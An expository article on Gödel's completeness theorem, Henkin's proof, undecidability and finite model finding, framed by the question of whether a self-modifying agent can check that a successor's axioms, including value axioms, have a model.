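# Gödel's completeness theorem and whether an agent can verify that a successor's axioms have a model

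## The agent's question and the logic it requires

Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, published in 1930, states that a set of axioms in first-order logic, the usual formal language of mathematics, is consistent exactly when it has a model. A set is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and a model is a structure that makes every axiom in the set true. The theorem is relevant to self-modifying software because a program that reasons from axioms may replace itself with a version that reasons from different ones, and the new axioms ought to be checked first.

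The present agent reasons in a theory T and acts on what it proves from T. If it switches to its proposed successor, the successor will reason in a theory S and act on what it proves from S. Some axioms of S may be value axioms, which determine which outcomes are better or which acts are permissible.

One worked-out design of this kind is the Gödel machine. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program whose starting code has two parts, a routine (possibly a poor one) for dealing with its environment and a proof searcher. The searcher generates pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. Once it finds a proof that running the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace all the code, including the searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, the environment and the rewards. One of Schmidhuber's sample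 reward axioms, a value axiom in the sense above, adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain two-bit input is 11.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, uses a simpler setup, in which a machine may perform a given action once it has verified a given sentence. Much of the later work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a self-improving agent can reason reliably about its future versions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use "tile" for properties that an agent keeps over time, and note that earlier research on tiling dealt with agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion.

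Today's agents mostly change by other means. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which an agent proposes a code patch, a new prompt or a new checkpoint, and a reward model, a test suite or an automated reviewer accepts or rejects it. This evaluation has to stop and give an answer, but whether the new version is better depends on behaviour with no fixed bound. A check on axioms has the same problem, because it must end even though there are infinitely many possible proofs from S.

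A contradiction in S would be very bad for such an agent, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Suppose S proves both that outcome a is better than outcome b and that a is not better than b. Since a is better than b, either a is better than b or erasing the agent's memory is permissible (an "or" statement is true if at least one side is true). But a is not better than b, so erasing the memory is permissible. The same argument can prove that any other act is permissible, and that any act is prohibited.

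A successor that acts on whatever it proves could therefore justify any action, and what it did would depend on which proof its search found first. In a Gödel machine with contradictory axioms, the searcher could prove that any rewrite raises utility. Checking proofs more closely would not help, because every inference in the argument above is correct and the fault is in the axioms. Schmidhuber's machine already rules out incorrect inferences by restricting how it writes proofs to six instructions. The shortest proof of a contradiction might also be so long that the successor runs for years without finding it.

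### Sentences, proofs and structures

A first-order language has a fixed set of symbols: variables, the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "every" and "some", usually an equals sign, and whatever names, functions and relations the subject needs. "First-order" means that "every" and "some" range over individual things, not over their sets or properties. The language of arithmetic has 0, +, × and a stroke for "the next number", so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. A sentence is a formula in which every variable is bound by an "every" or a "some", such as ∀x∀y (x + y = y + x), which reads "for every x and every y, x + y equals y + x".

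Axioms are the sentences that reasoning starts from. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, 0′ + 0 = 0′ follows in one step from the axiom ∀x (x + 0 = x). A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. Panu Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, also requires that a program can decide whether any given sentence is an axiom, so that a machine can decide whether a given list of formulas is a proof.

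Two theories come up constantly in this subject. First-order Peano arithmetic, or PA, has seven axioms about the next number, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each formula of the language, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given formula is an axiom is routine. ZFC, the standard axiom system for sets, is far stronger than PA and more than covers ordinary mathematics. A typical axiom of ZFC is that any two sets are both members of some set.

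A structure gives the symbols meaning by supplying a domain of objects and an interpretation of each symbol. In the natural numbers with ordinary addition, the sentence ∀x∀y (x + y = y + x) is true. If the domain instead consists of strings of letters and + joins two strings end to end, the sentence is false, because "ab" + "c" is "abc" while "c" + "ab" is "cab". A model of a theory is a structure in which every axiom is true, and a theory is satisfiable if it has at least one model. A theory whose only axiom is the sentence above is satisfiable, and so is a theory whose only axiom is its negation, but a theory with both axioms is not.

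A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, an online textbook, lists three versions of this definition that are equivalent in classical logic: the theory does not prove both A and not-A for any sentence A; it does not prove some fixed absurdity; there is at least one sentence it does not prove. The third is equivalent to the first because a contradiction implies every sentence, a principle called explosion. A theory with a model is consistent, since correct inferences from true sentences yield only true sentences, and no structure makes both A and not-A true. The completeness theorem establishes the converse, that every consistent first-order theory has a model.

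Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. The ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model of arithmetic, and a theory is sound if it proves only sentences that are true there. A theory whose single axiom is 0′ = 0 is consistent because it has a model, in which 0 is the only element and the next number after 0 is 0 again. But the theory is not sound, because in the standard model the next number after 0 is 1.

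### Proofs as numbers

To examine S, an agent has to reason about proofs from S, but T may be a theory of numbers or sets rather than of proofs. An idea of David Hilbert's helps here. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts that when ZFC was new, many mathematicians feared it would turn out to be contradictory. Hilbert pointed out that the question is whether a deduction of a contradiction exists, and that a deduction is a finite object even when it is about infinite sets.

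Finite objects can be coded as numbers. The scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* assigns a number to each symbol, such as 1 to the symbol 0, 2 to the stroke, and 5 to the equals sign. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these numbers as exponents on the first three primes gives the formula's code, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Decoding is also mechanical and works by factoring. For example, 18 = 2¹ × 3² gives the sequence 1, 2, which is the expression 0′. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can also be coded as a single number.

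Once proofs are numbers, "x codes a proof from S of the sentence with code y" is a relation between numbers that a program can check. From it one can build two kinds of arithmetical sentence that matter for the agent:

- Prov_S(φ) is the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ from S". Prov_PA(0 = 0), for example, is true, since PA does prove that 0 = 0.
- Con(S) is the sentence "no number codes a proof of a contradiction from S". For PA it comes to this: no number codes a proof from PA that 0 = 0′.

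Con(S) is a claim about numbers even if S's axioms are entirely about outcomes and acts. It can therefore be expressed in T without a word for "better", as long as T contains enough arithmetic.

Con(S) is a Π1 ("pi-one") sentence, one of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". Prov_S(φ) is a Σ1 ("sigma-one") sentence, one of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". For example, a program can check, for any n, whether the first n decimal digits of π contain a run of a hundred 9s (Weaver uses this example for another purpose). "No such run ever occurs" is Π1, and "such a run occurs somewhere" is Σ1. If the run exists, a long enough search will find it, which proves the Σ1 sentence and refutes the Π1 sentence. If it doesn't exist, the search will continue forever without settling either sentence.

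### Four things that "checked" could mean

Suppose somebody reports that an agent has checked its successor's axioms. The report could mean four quite different things.

It could mean that the agent looked for a contradiction and has found none so far. The strength of that evidence depends on how far it looked. In the coding above, the smallest number that codes a string of ten symbols is the product of the first ten primes, about 6.5 billion. A program that tried every number up to six billion would not have reached any formula of ten symbols, or any proof containing one. Practical provers search much more efficiently, but when one runs out of time, its result still applies only to the proofs it covered.

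A proof of Con(S) is a finite text that a program can check, and it rules out every derivation of a contradiction in S, however long. But it is only as reliable as the theory it comes from. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* concludes that a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to believe in it. A proof of Con(S) from T is better evidence, provided there is independent reason to trust T.

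The agent might instead have a specific model of S, with a defined domain, defined meanings for the symbols, and a demonstration that each axiom is true in it. If the domain and the list of axioms are both finite, a program can check every case. If the domain is infinite, the demonstration has to be another proof in T, and T has to be strong enough to describe the structure. A model establishes that S is consistent and also shows one thing that "better" could mean if the axioms of S were true. The completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent S has a model, but the agent can know that a model exists without having a description of one.

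Finally, the agent might have a proof that whatever S proves is true. For this it needs the reflection schema, which consists of the sentence "if S proves φ, then φ" for each φ. Weaver characterises soundness by this schema and notes that consistency is in effect a special case. If φ is the sentence 0 = 0′, the schema gives "if S proves 0 = 0′, then 0 = 0′", and since 0 = 0′ is false, S does not prove it.

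Truth doesn't follow from the three weaker results, though it is easy to assume it does. No search will find a contradiction in the little theory with the axiom 0′ = 0, a few lines prove that it is consistent, and its one-element model is easy to inspect. Yet an agent that trusted it about numbers would conclude that 1 equals 0. Truth is the property an agent would most like to establish before it lets S choose its acts. It is also the hardest of the four to establish because of the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent reasoning in T cannot prove that the conclusions of a successor using T are true. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as ruling out full certification of a successor.

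### Three small theories of value

Suppose that the value axioms of S come from one of three small theories, V0, V1 and V2. Their language has a single relation symbol, ≻. The variables range over outcomes, and x ≻ y means that x is better than y.

V0 has two axioms:

- ∀x ¬(x ≻ x). No outcome is better than itself, or in the logicians' word, "better than" is irreflexive.
- ∀x∀y∀z ((x ≻ y and y ≻ z) → x ≻ z). If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. This is transitivity.

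V1 has the axioms of V0 and one more:

- ∀x∃y (y ≻ x). Every outcome has a better one.

V2 has the axioms of V1 and one more:

- ∃x∀y ¬(y ≻ x). Some outcome has none better.

Even V0 is not neutral about value. Irreflexivity is hard to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives it from asymmetry (if x is better than y, then y is not better than x), which most writers take to be part of what "better" means. Transitivity is easier to dispute. The same entry retells George Schumm's example of circular preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally good, box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one.

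Defenders of transitivity answer that such a person is open to exploitation. If a stamp collector has circular preferences over three stamps and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp, then after three swaps the collector has the original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that the collector would always pay some amount for the next swap, however much they had already spent, and critics can reject that assumption. A designer who writes V0 into a successor therefore takes a side in an ongoing dispute, even before adding anything about whether there is a best outcome.

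Before an agent that reasons in T is replaced by a successor that reasons in S, can the agent verify that the axioms of S, including the value axioms, have a model?

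## Why every consistent first-order theory has a model

The completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent first-order theory S has a model, whether its axioms are about numbers, sets or outcomes. The agent still has to find out whether S is consistent, and the theorem doesn't help with that because of one step in its proof.

### Two forms of one theorem

The theorem has two common forms:

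- If a sentence is true in every model of a theory, then the theory proves it.
- If a theory is consistent, then it has a model.

The name "completeness" fits the form of the theorem about proof, which says that the rules of first-order logic are enough to prove everything that follows from the axioms. Take V0, whose axioms are that no outcome is better than itself and that "better than" is transitive. In every model of V0, if x is better than y (x ≻ y), then y is not better than x. By the theorem, this must be provable from V0, and the proof is short. If x ≻ y and y ≻ x, then transitivity gives x ≻ x, which contradicts the first axiom.

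Each form implies the other. Suppose every consistent theory has a model, and suppose a sentence φ is true in every model of S. Then the theory consisting of S and not-φ has no model, so it is inconsistent, and therefore S proves φ.

For the other direction, suppose theories prove every sentence that is true in all their models, and suppose S has no model. Then every sentence is true in all models of S, because there is no model in which it is false. This includes "A and not-A", so S proves a contradiction. A consistent S must therefore have a model.

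"Complete" has a different meaning in Gödel's later *incompleteness* theorems, where a theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. V0 is not complete in this sense. It neither proves nor refutes the sentence "of any two different outcomes, one is better", because the sentence is true in some models of V0 and false in others. It is true in the natural numbers if "better" means "greater", and false in a pair of outcomes with neither better than the other.

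### From Hilbert's slogan to Gödel's proof

The idea that consistency is enough for existence is older than the theorem. Dean (2020), in *On consistency and existence in mathematics*, traces it to letters between Hilbert and the logician Gottlob Frege about Hilbert's 1899 book on geometry. Frege wrote that axioms are true, so they can't contradict one another. Hilbert replied that he had always said the reverse, that if the axioms do not contradict one another, "then they are true and the things defined by the axioms exist".

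Frege doubted that consistency implies existence. He asked whether, if the propositions that a is an intelligent being, that a is omnipresent, and that a is omnipotent were consistent, it would follow that such a being exists. Dean answers that the three sentences do have a model, but a simple one in which a is the Empire State Building and all three predicates apply to it. A model only has to make the sentences true under some interpretation of their words, which need not be the intended one.

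A 1928 textbook by Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann set out rules for first-order logic and listed as unsolved whether they prove every formula that is true in all structures. Gödel proved that they do in his 1929 dissertation at the University of Vienna, and published a shorter version in 1930. In the dissertation's introduction, he pointed out that the result also means that every consistent set of first-order axioms has a model. Gödel thought this needed a proof, although someone who equates existence with consistency would see nothing to prove. The mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had insisted that consistency alone does not show that a model can be constructed. The usual way to show that axioms were consistent was to exhibit a model, and Gödel's theorem guaranteed that consistent axioms always have one.

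Gödel's proof builds the model out of numbers. It first reduces the problem to sentences in which all uses of "every" come before any use of "some". V1, which adds to V0 the axiom that every outcome has a better one, can be written as a single sentence of this kind: for every x, y and z there is a w such that x is not better than itself, x is better than z if x is better than y and y is better than z, and w is better than x.

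We substitute numbers for the variables, going through all the triples of natural numbers for x, y and z and each time using a number for w that has not come up before. Each instance then contains only simple statements such as 1 ≻ 0, combined using words such as "not", "and" and "if", so a truth table can determine whether the first n instances can all be true together.

If for some n the first n instances cannot all be true together, the original sentence is refutable, because it implies that there are objects of which those instances are true. Otherwise, for each n there is a truth assignment that makes the first n instances true, and Gödel merged these assignments into one. The first simple statement is true in infinitely many of the assignments or false in infinitely many. He gave it a value that it has infinitely often, discarded the assignments that disagree, and went on to the next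 statement. The resulting assignment makes every instance true, so the natural numbers are a model when "better" is defined by that assignment.

Paul Bernays, Hilbert's collaborator, objected that the proof is not constructive. It relies on the fact that one of the two values must occur infinitely often, but gives no method for finding out which.

### Henkin's construction

Most courses now teach a different proof, by the American logician Leon Henkin. In *The Discovery of My Completeness Proofs* (1996), Henkin recalled finding it by accident while trying to prove something else for his Princeton thesis, submitted in 1947. He published it in *The Completeness of the First-Order Functional Calculus* (1949), when the only other proofs in print were Gödel's and a variant by Hilbert and Bernays. Henkin's proof needs less preparation, since it doesn't rewrite sentences into a special form, and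 it also works for languages with uncountably many symbols. Its main idea is to build the model out of the language itself.

Henkin's paper alternates between extending the theory and adding new names. Many courses, such as Rose-Hulman's *Completeness for FOL*, add all the names at the start, which is easier to follow.

For each formula φ(x), we add a new name c, called a witness constant, and the axiom "if anything satisfies φ, then c does". The new names allow new formulas, so we repeat this step infinitely many times. These additions cannot make a consistent theory inconsistent. If one of these axioms did, the theory without it would prove that something satisfies φ and that c does not. But that theory has no axioms about c, so its proof that c does not satisfy φ would work for any object. It would then also prove that nothing satisfies φ, which means it was already inconsistent.

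In V1 the witnesses form an endless chain. In first-order logic at least one thing always exists, so let c₀ be the witness for "something exists". By the third axiom of V1, something is better than c₀. Let c₁ be the witness for that, so c₁ ≻ c₀. In the same way there is a c₂ with c₂ ≻ c₁, then a c₃, and so on. No outcome appears twice in the chain. If c₅ were the same outcome as c₂, for example, that outcome would be better than itself, since c₅ ≻ c₂ by transitivity. So V1 has no finite model. Dean notes that Hilbert and Bernays used a theory of this form in 1934 as an example of axioms that only an infinite structure can satisfy.

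The next step extends the theory so that it decides every sentence of the enlarged language. We list these sentences and go through them in order, adding each one that keeps the theory consistent. The resulting set, S*, is consistent because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences, all of which were present at some finite stage. For every sentence A, S* also contains either A or not-A. If A was left out, it conflicted with sentences already accepted, so not-A follows from them and adding it keeps the theory consistent.

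Kohlhase (2025) points out in *Completeness of First-Order Natural Deduction* that the result depends on the order of the list. If A and not-A are each consistent with the theory, the one listed first is added. V1 does not settle whether, of any two different outcomes, one is better, so the order of the list decides this substantive question about value. If the sentence saying that one is always better comes before its negation, the model will rank all outcomes in a single line. Otherwise, some outcomes will be incomparable.

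The elements of the model are the names themselves, so c₀ stands for itself. One name is better than another in the model exactly when S* contains the corresponding sentence. If S* contains an equation between two names, they count as one element. In a language with function symbols, compound terms such as 0′′ are elements too.

It remains to show that a sentence is true in this structure exactly when it is in S*. The argument goes from simpler sentences to more complex ones:

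- For a simple sentence such as c₁ ≻ c₀, this holds by the definition of the structure.
- If it holds for A, it holds for not-A, because S* contains exactly one of the two.
- If it holds for A and for B, it holds for "A and B", because S* contains "A and B" exactly when it contains both parts.
- If "something satisfies φ" is in S*, then so is φ(c) for its witness c. That sentence is simpler, so it is true, and therefore something does satisfy φ. Conversely, if some name makes φ true, then S* contains φ for that name, and so also contains "something satisfies φ".

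The other logical words can be defined from these. The axioms of S are all in S*, so they are all true in the structure, which is therefore a model of S.

The argument for "something satisfies φ" depends on the witnesses. Without them, V1 might have only the name c₀. S* would then contain "something is better than c₀", but the domain would contain nothing better than c₀.

The model's elements are names, so a consistent theory in an ordinary first-order language has a model whose elements we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on. This applies even to ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, although ZFC proves that some sets are too large to number in this way.

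### The step no program can carry out

A program could do nearly all of this. It could add the witnesses, list the sentences and, given S*, read off which names are better than which others. But it could not, in general, decide whether adding the next sentence on the list would keep the theory consistent.

Whether a sentence is safe to add is a Π1 question, so when it is safe, a search for a contradiction goes on forever and the program never gets to the next sentence. No other method works in all cases either. Dean observes that a program that could always answer this kind of question could also settle every Π1 sentence of arithmetic, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

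The proof doesn't require a way to find out whether adding a given sentence keeps the theory consistent. Either it does or it doesn't, and S* is well defined in both cases. But an agent that wants to inspect the model would have to build S*, which requires the answers to infinitely many consistency questions. It would first need to know that S itself is consistent, which is what it was trying to find out.

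Even a finished model of this kind might be hard to interpret. Dean describes how Bernays's form of the method turns Hilbert's geometry into a structure whose points are natural numbers. The point 42 may lie "between" 2 and 17 in this structure, because betweenness depends on how the construction codes sentences, not on size or space. Similarly, Henkin's model of V1 contains witnesses for many formulas besides the chain, and one witness might be better than another only because of the order of sentences on the list.

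V1 has a simple model, the natural numbers with "better" meaning "greater". The completeness theorem gives no method for finding such a simple model. Some consistent theories have no model whose relations a program can compute.

### Theories with infinitely many axioms

The completeness theorem applies even to theories with infinitely many axioms, such as PA and ZFC. It implies that a theory has a model if every finite set of its axioms has one, a result called the compactness theorem.

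To see why, suppose the whole theory has no model. By completeness, it proves a contradiction. Proofs are finite, so this one uses only finitely many axioms. Those axioms are inconsistent by themselves, so they have no model either.

For example, we can add to V0 infinitely many names a₀, a₁, a₂, … and the axioms a₁ ≻ a₀, a₂ ≻ a₁, and so on. A finite set of the resulting axioms that mentions only the names up to a₁₀ has a model with eleven outcomes in a row. Every finite set has a similar model, so by compactness the whole theory has a model, which must be infinite.

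For an agent checking S, this means that if an infinite set of axioms, such as those of ZFC, is contradictory, then some finite subset of it is too. But there are infinitely many finite subsets, so the agent can't check them all one at a time. It needs a single argument that covers every finite subset, like the one about outcomes in a row.

Compactness also limits what first-order axioms can express. Henkin showed that if a theory has finite models of arbitrarily large size, it also has an infinite one. The proof adds the axioms "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things" and so on, and then applies compactness. So a designer who wants the successor to assume that there are finitely many outcomes, without setting a maximum, can't express exactly that with any set of first-order axioms.

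### Where the equivalence fails

A designer might respond by using a stronger language, such as second-order logic, where "every" and "some" can also range over sets of individuals. Under full semantics, "every set" means every set of individuals in the domain, including sets that no formula describes. A theory can then be consistent and still have no model.

For example, we can keep V0 and the chain axioms a₁ ≻ a₀, a₂ ≻ a₁ and so on, and add the second-order axiom that every nonempty set of outcomes has a member that no other member is better than. This theory has no model, because each aₙ₊₁ is better than aₙ, so the set of all the aₙ has no such member. But the theory doesn't prove a contradiction, because a proof would use only finitely many of the axioms, and a long enough finite chain of outcomes satisfies those. Better proof rules wouldn't yield a contradiction either, as long as their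 proofs are finite and they never lead from truth to falsehood.

A theory with finitely many axioms can also be consistent and have no model. Gödel indicated in 1930 why his theorem does not extend to higher-order logic, and Dean gives the modern version of the argument. In second-order arithmetic, a single induction axiom covers every set of numbers. Under full semantics, the theory's only models are the ordinary natural numbers and exact copies of them. If second-order arithmetic is consistent, adding the sentence "second-order arithmetic is inconsistent" produces no contradiction, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But the added sentence is then false of the ordinary numbers, so the enlarged theory has no model.

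Henkin (1950), in *Completeness in the Theory of Types*, restored the equivalence by allowing more structures to count as models. A general model, or Henkin model, has its own collection of sets, and "every set" ranges only over that collection. The collection must include every set that a formula of the language can define, but it may leave out others. Sets then behave like a second kind of individual, and Henkin's first-order construction can be adapted to them.

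On this reading, the theory about the endless chain does have a model. The model contains a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, as well as outcomes above all of them. Its collection of sets leaves out the set of all the aₙ, so the axiom about best members holds for every set in the collection. The designer presumably added that axiom to rule out endless chains of improvement, but the model still contains one. With general models, a proof of consistency again guarantees a model, but "every set" may cover fewer sets in that model than the designer intended.

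This matters in practice because several widely used proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs) are based on higher-order logic (HOL), which extends second-order logic to functions, sets of sets and so on. Popescu's *Completing Gordon's Higher-Order Logic* studies the version that HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL share. It defines general models for this version, adds a rule about type definitions and an axiom about choice, and gives a pen-and-paper proof that the enlarged system is complete for those models.

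In August 2026 a computer checked a proof of this kind for a closely related logic, the simple theory of types that Alonzo Church introduced in 1940. *A deep embedding of HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner 2026), an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, represents the formulas and proofs of Church's logic as data inside Isabelle/HOL. It then proves that the logic's rules derive exactly the formulas that are true in all Henkin models with infinitely many values. To Benzmüller and Kirchner's knowledge, this is the first machine-checked completeness proof for higher-order logic (HOL) carried out within HOL. Earlier projects checked completeness only for weaker logics, or checked other properties of HOL.

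The proof uses a method close to Henkin's. It extends a consistent set of formulas as far as possible while keeping it consistent, then builds a model from the set's terms. Completeness requires an infinite supply of names because each use of the rule for proving "every" statements needs a new one.

Benzmüller and Kirchner also proved that Church's logic is consistent by constructing a model in which every domain is finite. A finite model was possible because the logic they represented has no axiom requiring infinitely many things. Isabelle/HOL does have such an axiom, so their consistency proof covers a weaker system than the one they used to check it.

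## Searching for a contradiction or a model

An agent can test S without constructing Henkin's model by alternating between two searches, so that neither has to finish before the other can continue. The first goes through the proofs from S in order and stops if it reaches a contradiction. The second goes through structures with one element, then two, and so on, and stops if it reaches one in which every axiom of S is true.

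Each step takes finite time. If ≻ is the only relation symbol, a structure with n elements is determined by a yes or no for each of the n² ordered pairs. That gives 2 structures with one element, 16 with two and 512 with three. To check an axiom in a structure, the program tries all the elements wherever the axiom says "every" or "some". S must have finitely many axioms, because a program can't finish checking a structure against infinitely many one at a time.

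If S is inconsistent, a proof of a contradiction is somewhere on the list, so the proof search ends. If S has a finite model, the model search ends. The three small theories of value show what can happen:

- V2 fails quickly. Its last axiom says that some outcome m has none better, and its third axiom says that something is better than m. The contradiction takes only a few lines to prove.
- V0 passes at once. There are two structures with one element, and both axioms are true in the one where that element is not better than itself.
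- V1 never gets a result. The natural numbers are a model of it, so the proof search finds no contradiction. But its endless chain of ever better outcomes rules out a finite model, so the model search doesn't end either.

After a year of searching, the agent would have the same record for V1 as for an inconsistent theory whose shortest contradiction is very long. The agent could still prove V1 consistent by translating it into arithmetic, but it would have to find that argument by some means other than the search.

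Any consistent successor theory that includes PA has the same problem as V1. In PA, 0 is not the next number after any number, and no two numbers have the same next number. So 0, 0′, 0′′ and so on are all different, and every model is infinite. ZFC has no finite models either. If S includes either theory, the two searches can show that S is inconsistent, but they can't show that it has a model.

### Why no program settles every case

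In 1928 Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a method of deciding whether any first-order formula is true in all structures. This became known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". A sentence is true in all structures exactly when its negation has no model, so the same method would decide whether a sentence has a model. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that there is no such method. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing derived this from limits on what machines can compute about other machines.

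Suppose a program computes the digits of π and stops if it finds a hundred 9s in a row. First-order axioms can describe this program by stating what its memory contains at the start and how each step changes it. We then add an axiom that the program never stops.

If the program stops, the other axioms prove that it does, one step at a time, so the theory is inconsistent with its own axiom that the program never stops. If the program never stops, its actual run gives a model of the theory. The theory is therefore satisfiable exactly when the program runs forever. We can write similar axioms for any program, so we could use a method for deciding satisfiability to decide which programs stop, and no program can do that in every case.

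By the completeness theorem, a search for a contradiction will eventually find one if S is unsatisfiable. But no program can confirm satisfiability for every satisfiable S.

A designer who cares only about finite models faces a similar limit, because in 1950 the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide whether a first-order sentence has a finite model. A search will find a finite model if there is one, but no program can confirm in every case that there is none. This reverses the general case, where a program can always confirm that a sentence has no model but cannot always confirm that it has one. It follows that no proof system can prove exactly the sentences that are true in all finite structures, so the completeness theorem has no counterpart for finite structures.

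*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) gives a version of the proof that has been checked by the proof assistant Coq. It starts from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about cards. Each card has one string of letters at the top and another at the bottom, and the task is to lay cards in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows read the same. For example, laying the card a/ab and then the card ba/a gives "aba" in both rows. No program can decide for every set of cards whether the puzzle has a solution. The Coq proof turns each set of cards into a sentence that has a finite model exactly when the puzzle has a solution. These sentences can be written with a single two-place relation symbol, such as ≻.

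A third search could look for proofs that S has only infinite models, such as the argument from V1's endless chain. This would help with some theories, but it could not succeed for every theory that has only infinite models. Every finite list of axioms is inconsistent, has a finite model, or has only infinite models. If each case had a search that always confirmed it, running the three together would decide satisfiability, which is impossible.

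A time limit doesn't solve the problem either. If a program could calculate from the axioms of S how many steps are enough to find any contradiction, the agent could search for that many steps and conclude that S is consistent if it found none. This would decide satisfiability, which Church and Turing proved no program can do. So for any rule that a program can use to set time limits, there are inconsistent theories whose first contradiction appears only after the limit. By the same argument, Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no program can calculate, for every theory with a finite model, an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

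Even simple theories can require enormous search limits. If the digits of π behave like random digits, the first run of a hundred 9s should come after roughly 10¹⁰⁰ digits. An agent that followed the program step by step would never reach the contradiction in practice. The search does rule out contradictions with proofs up to some length, which is a weaker but still useful guarantee.

### Theories for which the search always ends

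A designer can avoid the problem by writing S in a part of first-order logic that has the finite model property, meaning that every satisfiable sentence in it has a finite model. *Succinct Definitions in the First Order Theory of Graphs* notes that satisfiability is then decidable, because for each sentence one of the two searches will find either a contradiction or a finite model.

One such class consists of sentences without function symbols in which every "some" comes before every "every". Logicians call it the Bernays–Schönfinkel class. Its sentences have the form

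∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ φ,

where φ contains no further "every" or "some". For these sentences we can calculate how large a structure the agent has to try.

Suppose such a sentence has a model, possibly an infinite one. The model contains elements a₁, …, aₙ that make the rest of the sentence true when we put them in for x₁, …, xₙ. We delete every other element and keep the relations among a₁, …, aₙ. In the original model, φ was true for every choice of the y's, including every choice from a₁, …, aₙ. Whether φ is true for particular elements depends only on the relations among them, which the deletion did not change. So the sentence is still true in the remaining model, which has at most n elements.

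If n is 0, we keep any one element, since a structure can't be empty. *On the Expressive Completeness of Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey Separation Logic* (2018) therefore gives the bound as the larger of 1 and n. If the language has names for particular outcomes, we must also keep those outcomes, so each name adds one to the bound.

For example, suppose a designer adds to V0 the preferences from Schumm's example of the ornament boxes: there are outcomes x, y and z with x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x. We can write the whole theory as one sentence with three uses of "some" followed by uses of "every", so if it has a model, it has one with at most three elements. There are 2 + 16 + 512 = 530 structures to check, and none of them satisfies the theory. The theory therefore has no model, and the agent can conclude from the completeness theorem that it is inconsistent, without deriving a contradiction from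 the axioms.

If the designer drops transitivity and keeps only the axiom that nothing is better than itself, the same search finds a model with three outcomes in a circle, each better than the next.

V1 is not in this class, because its third axiom, ∀x∃y (y ≻ x), puts "some" after "every". The axiom requires a better outcome for each outcome, so deleting elements might remove the only outcome better than a remaining one. Function symbols cause a similar problem, because a function's value at a remaining element might be a deleted element. A designer who wants a guaranteed answer from this method must therefore give up some fairly ordinary axioms.

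Other classes also have the finite model property, including ones named after Ackermann, Gödel and the logician Martin Löb. Some decidable classes contain sentences with only infinite models. Tendera (2017), in *Finite Model Reasoning in Expressive Fragments of First-Order Logic*, reviews work on two well-studied fragments and their extensions. One allows only two variables, and the other, the guarded fragment, restricts what "every" and "some" can range over. Many of the fragments Tendera discusses can express that the domain is infinite, so deciding whether a sentence has a finite model requires a separate method. Stating transitivity takes three variables, so V0 doesn't fit in the basic two-variable fragment.

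*Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (2026) covers further fragments without the finite model property. Instead of searching for finite structures, its method looks for finite descriptions of structures that may be infinite. "The natural numbers, with 'better' meaning 'greater'" is roughly this kind of description for V1. The paper extends an earlier version of the method to more fragments and more kinds of description. No such method can decide every first-order sentence, because Church and Turing showed that first-order logic as a whole is undecidable.

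### How a model finder works

Even when a bound exists, trying structures one by one soon becomes impractical. With a single two-place relation, there are about 69 billion structures with six elements. Practical model finders instead translate the axioms into propositional logic, which has only true-or-false variables joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". They pass the result to a SAT solver, a program that searches for variable values that make all the formulas true.

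Claessen and Sörensson describe the method and their finder, Paradox, in *New Techniques that Improve MACE-style Finite Model Finding*. The finder fixes a domain size and introduces a variable for each fact that might hold in the domain. With two outcomes, 1 and 2, the four variables stand for 1 ≻ 1, 1 ≻ 2, 2 ≻ 1 and 2 ≻ 2. Each axiom then becomes a set of propositional formulas in these variables.

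For V1, irreflexivity makes 1 ≻ 1 and 2 ≻ 2 false. The axiom that every outcome has a better one becomes "1 ≻ 1 or 2 ≻ 1" together with "1 ≻ 2 or 2 ≻ 2", so 2 ≻ 1 and 1 ≻ 2 must both be true. Transitivity then requires 1 ≻ 1, which is false. No truth values satisfy all the formulas, so V1 has no model with two elements, and the finder tries three. If the language has functions, the finder adds variables such as "f(1) = 2" and formulas saying that f has exactly one value for each element.

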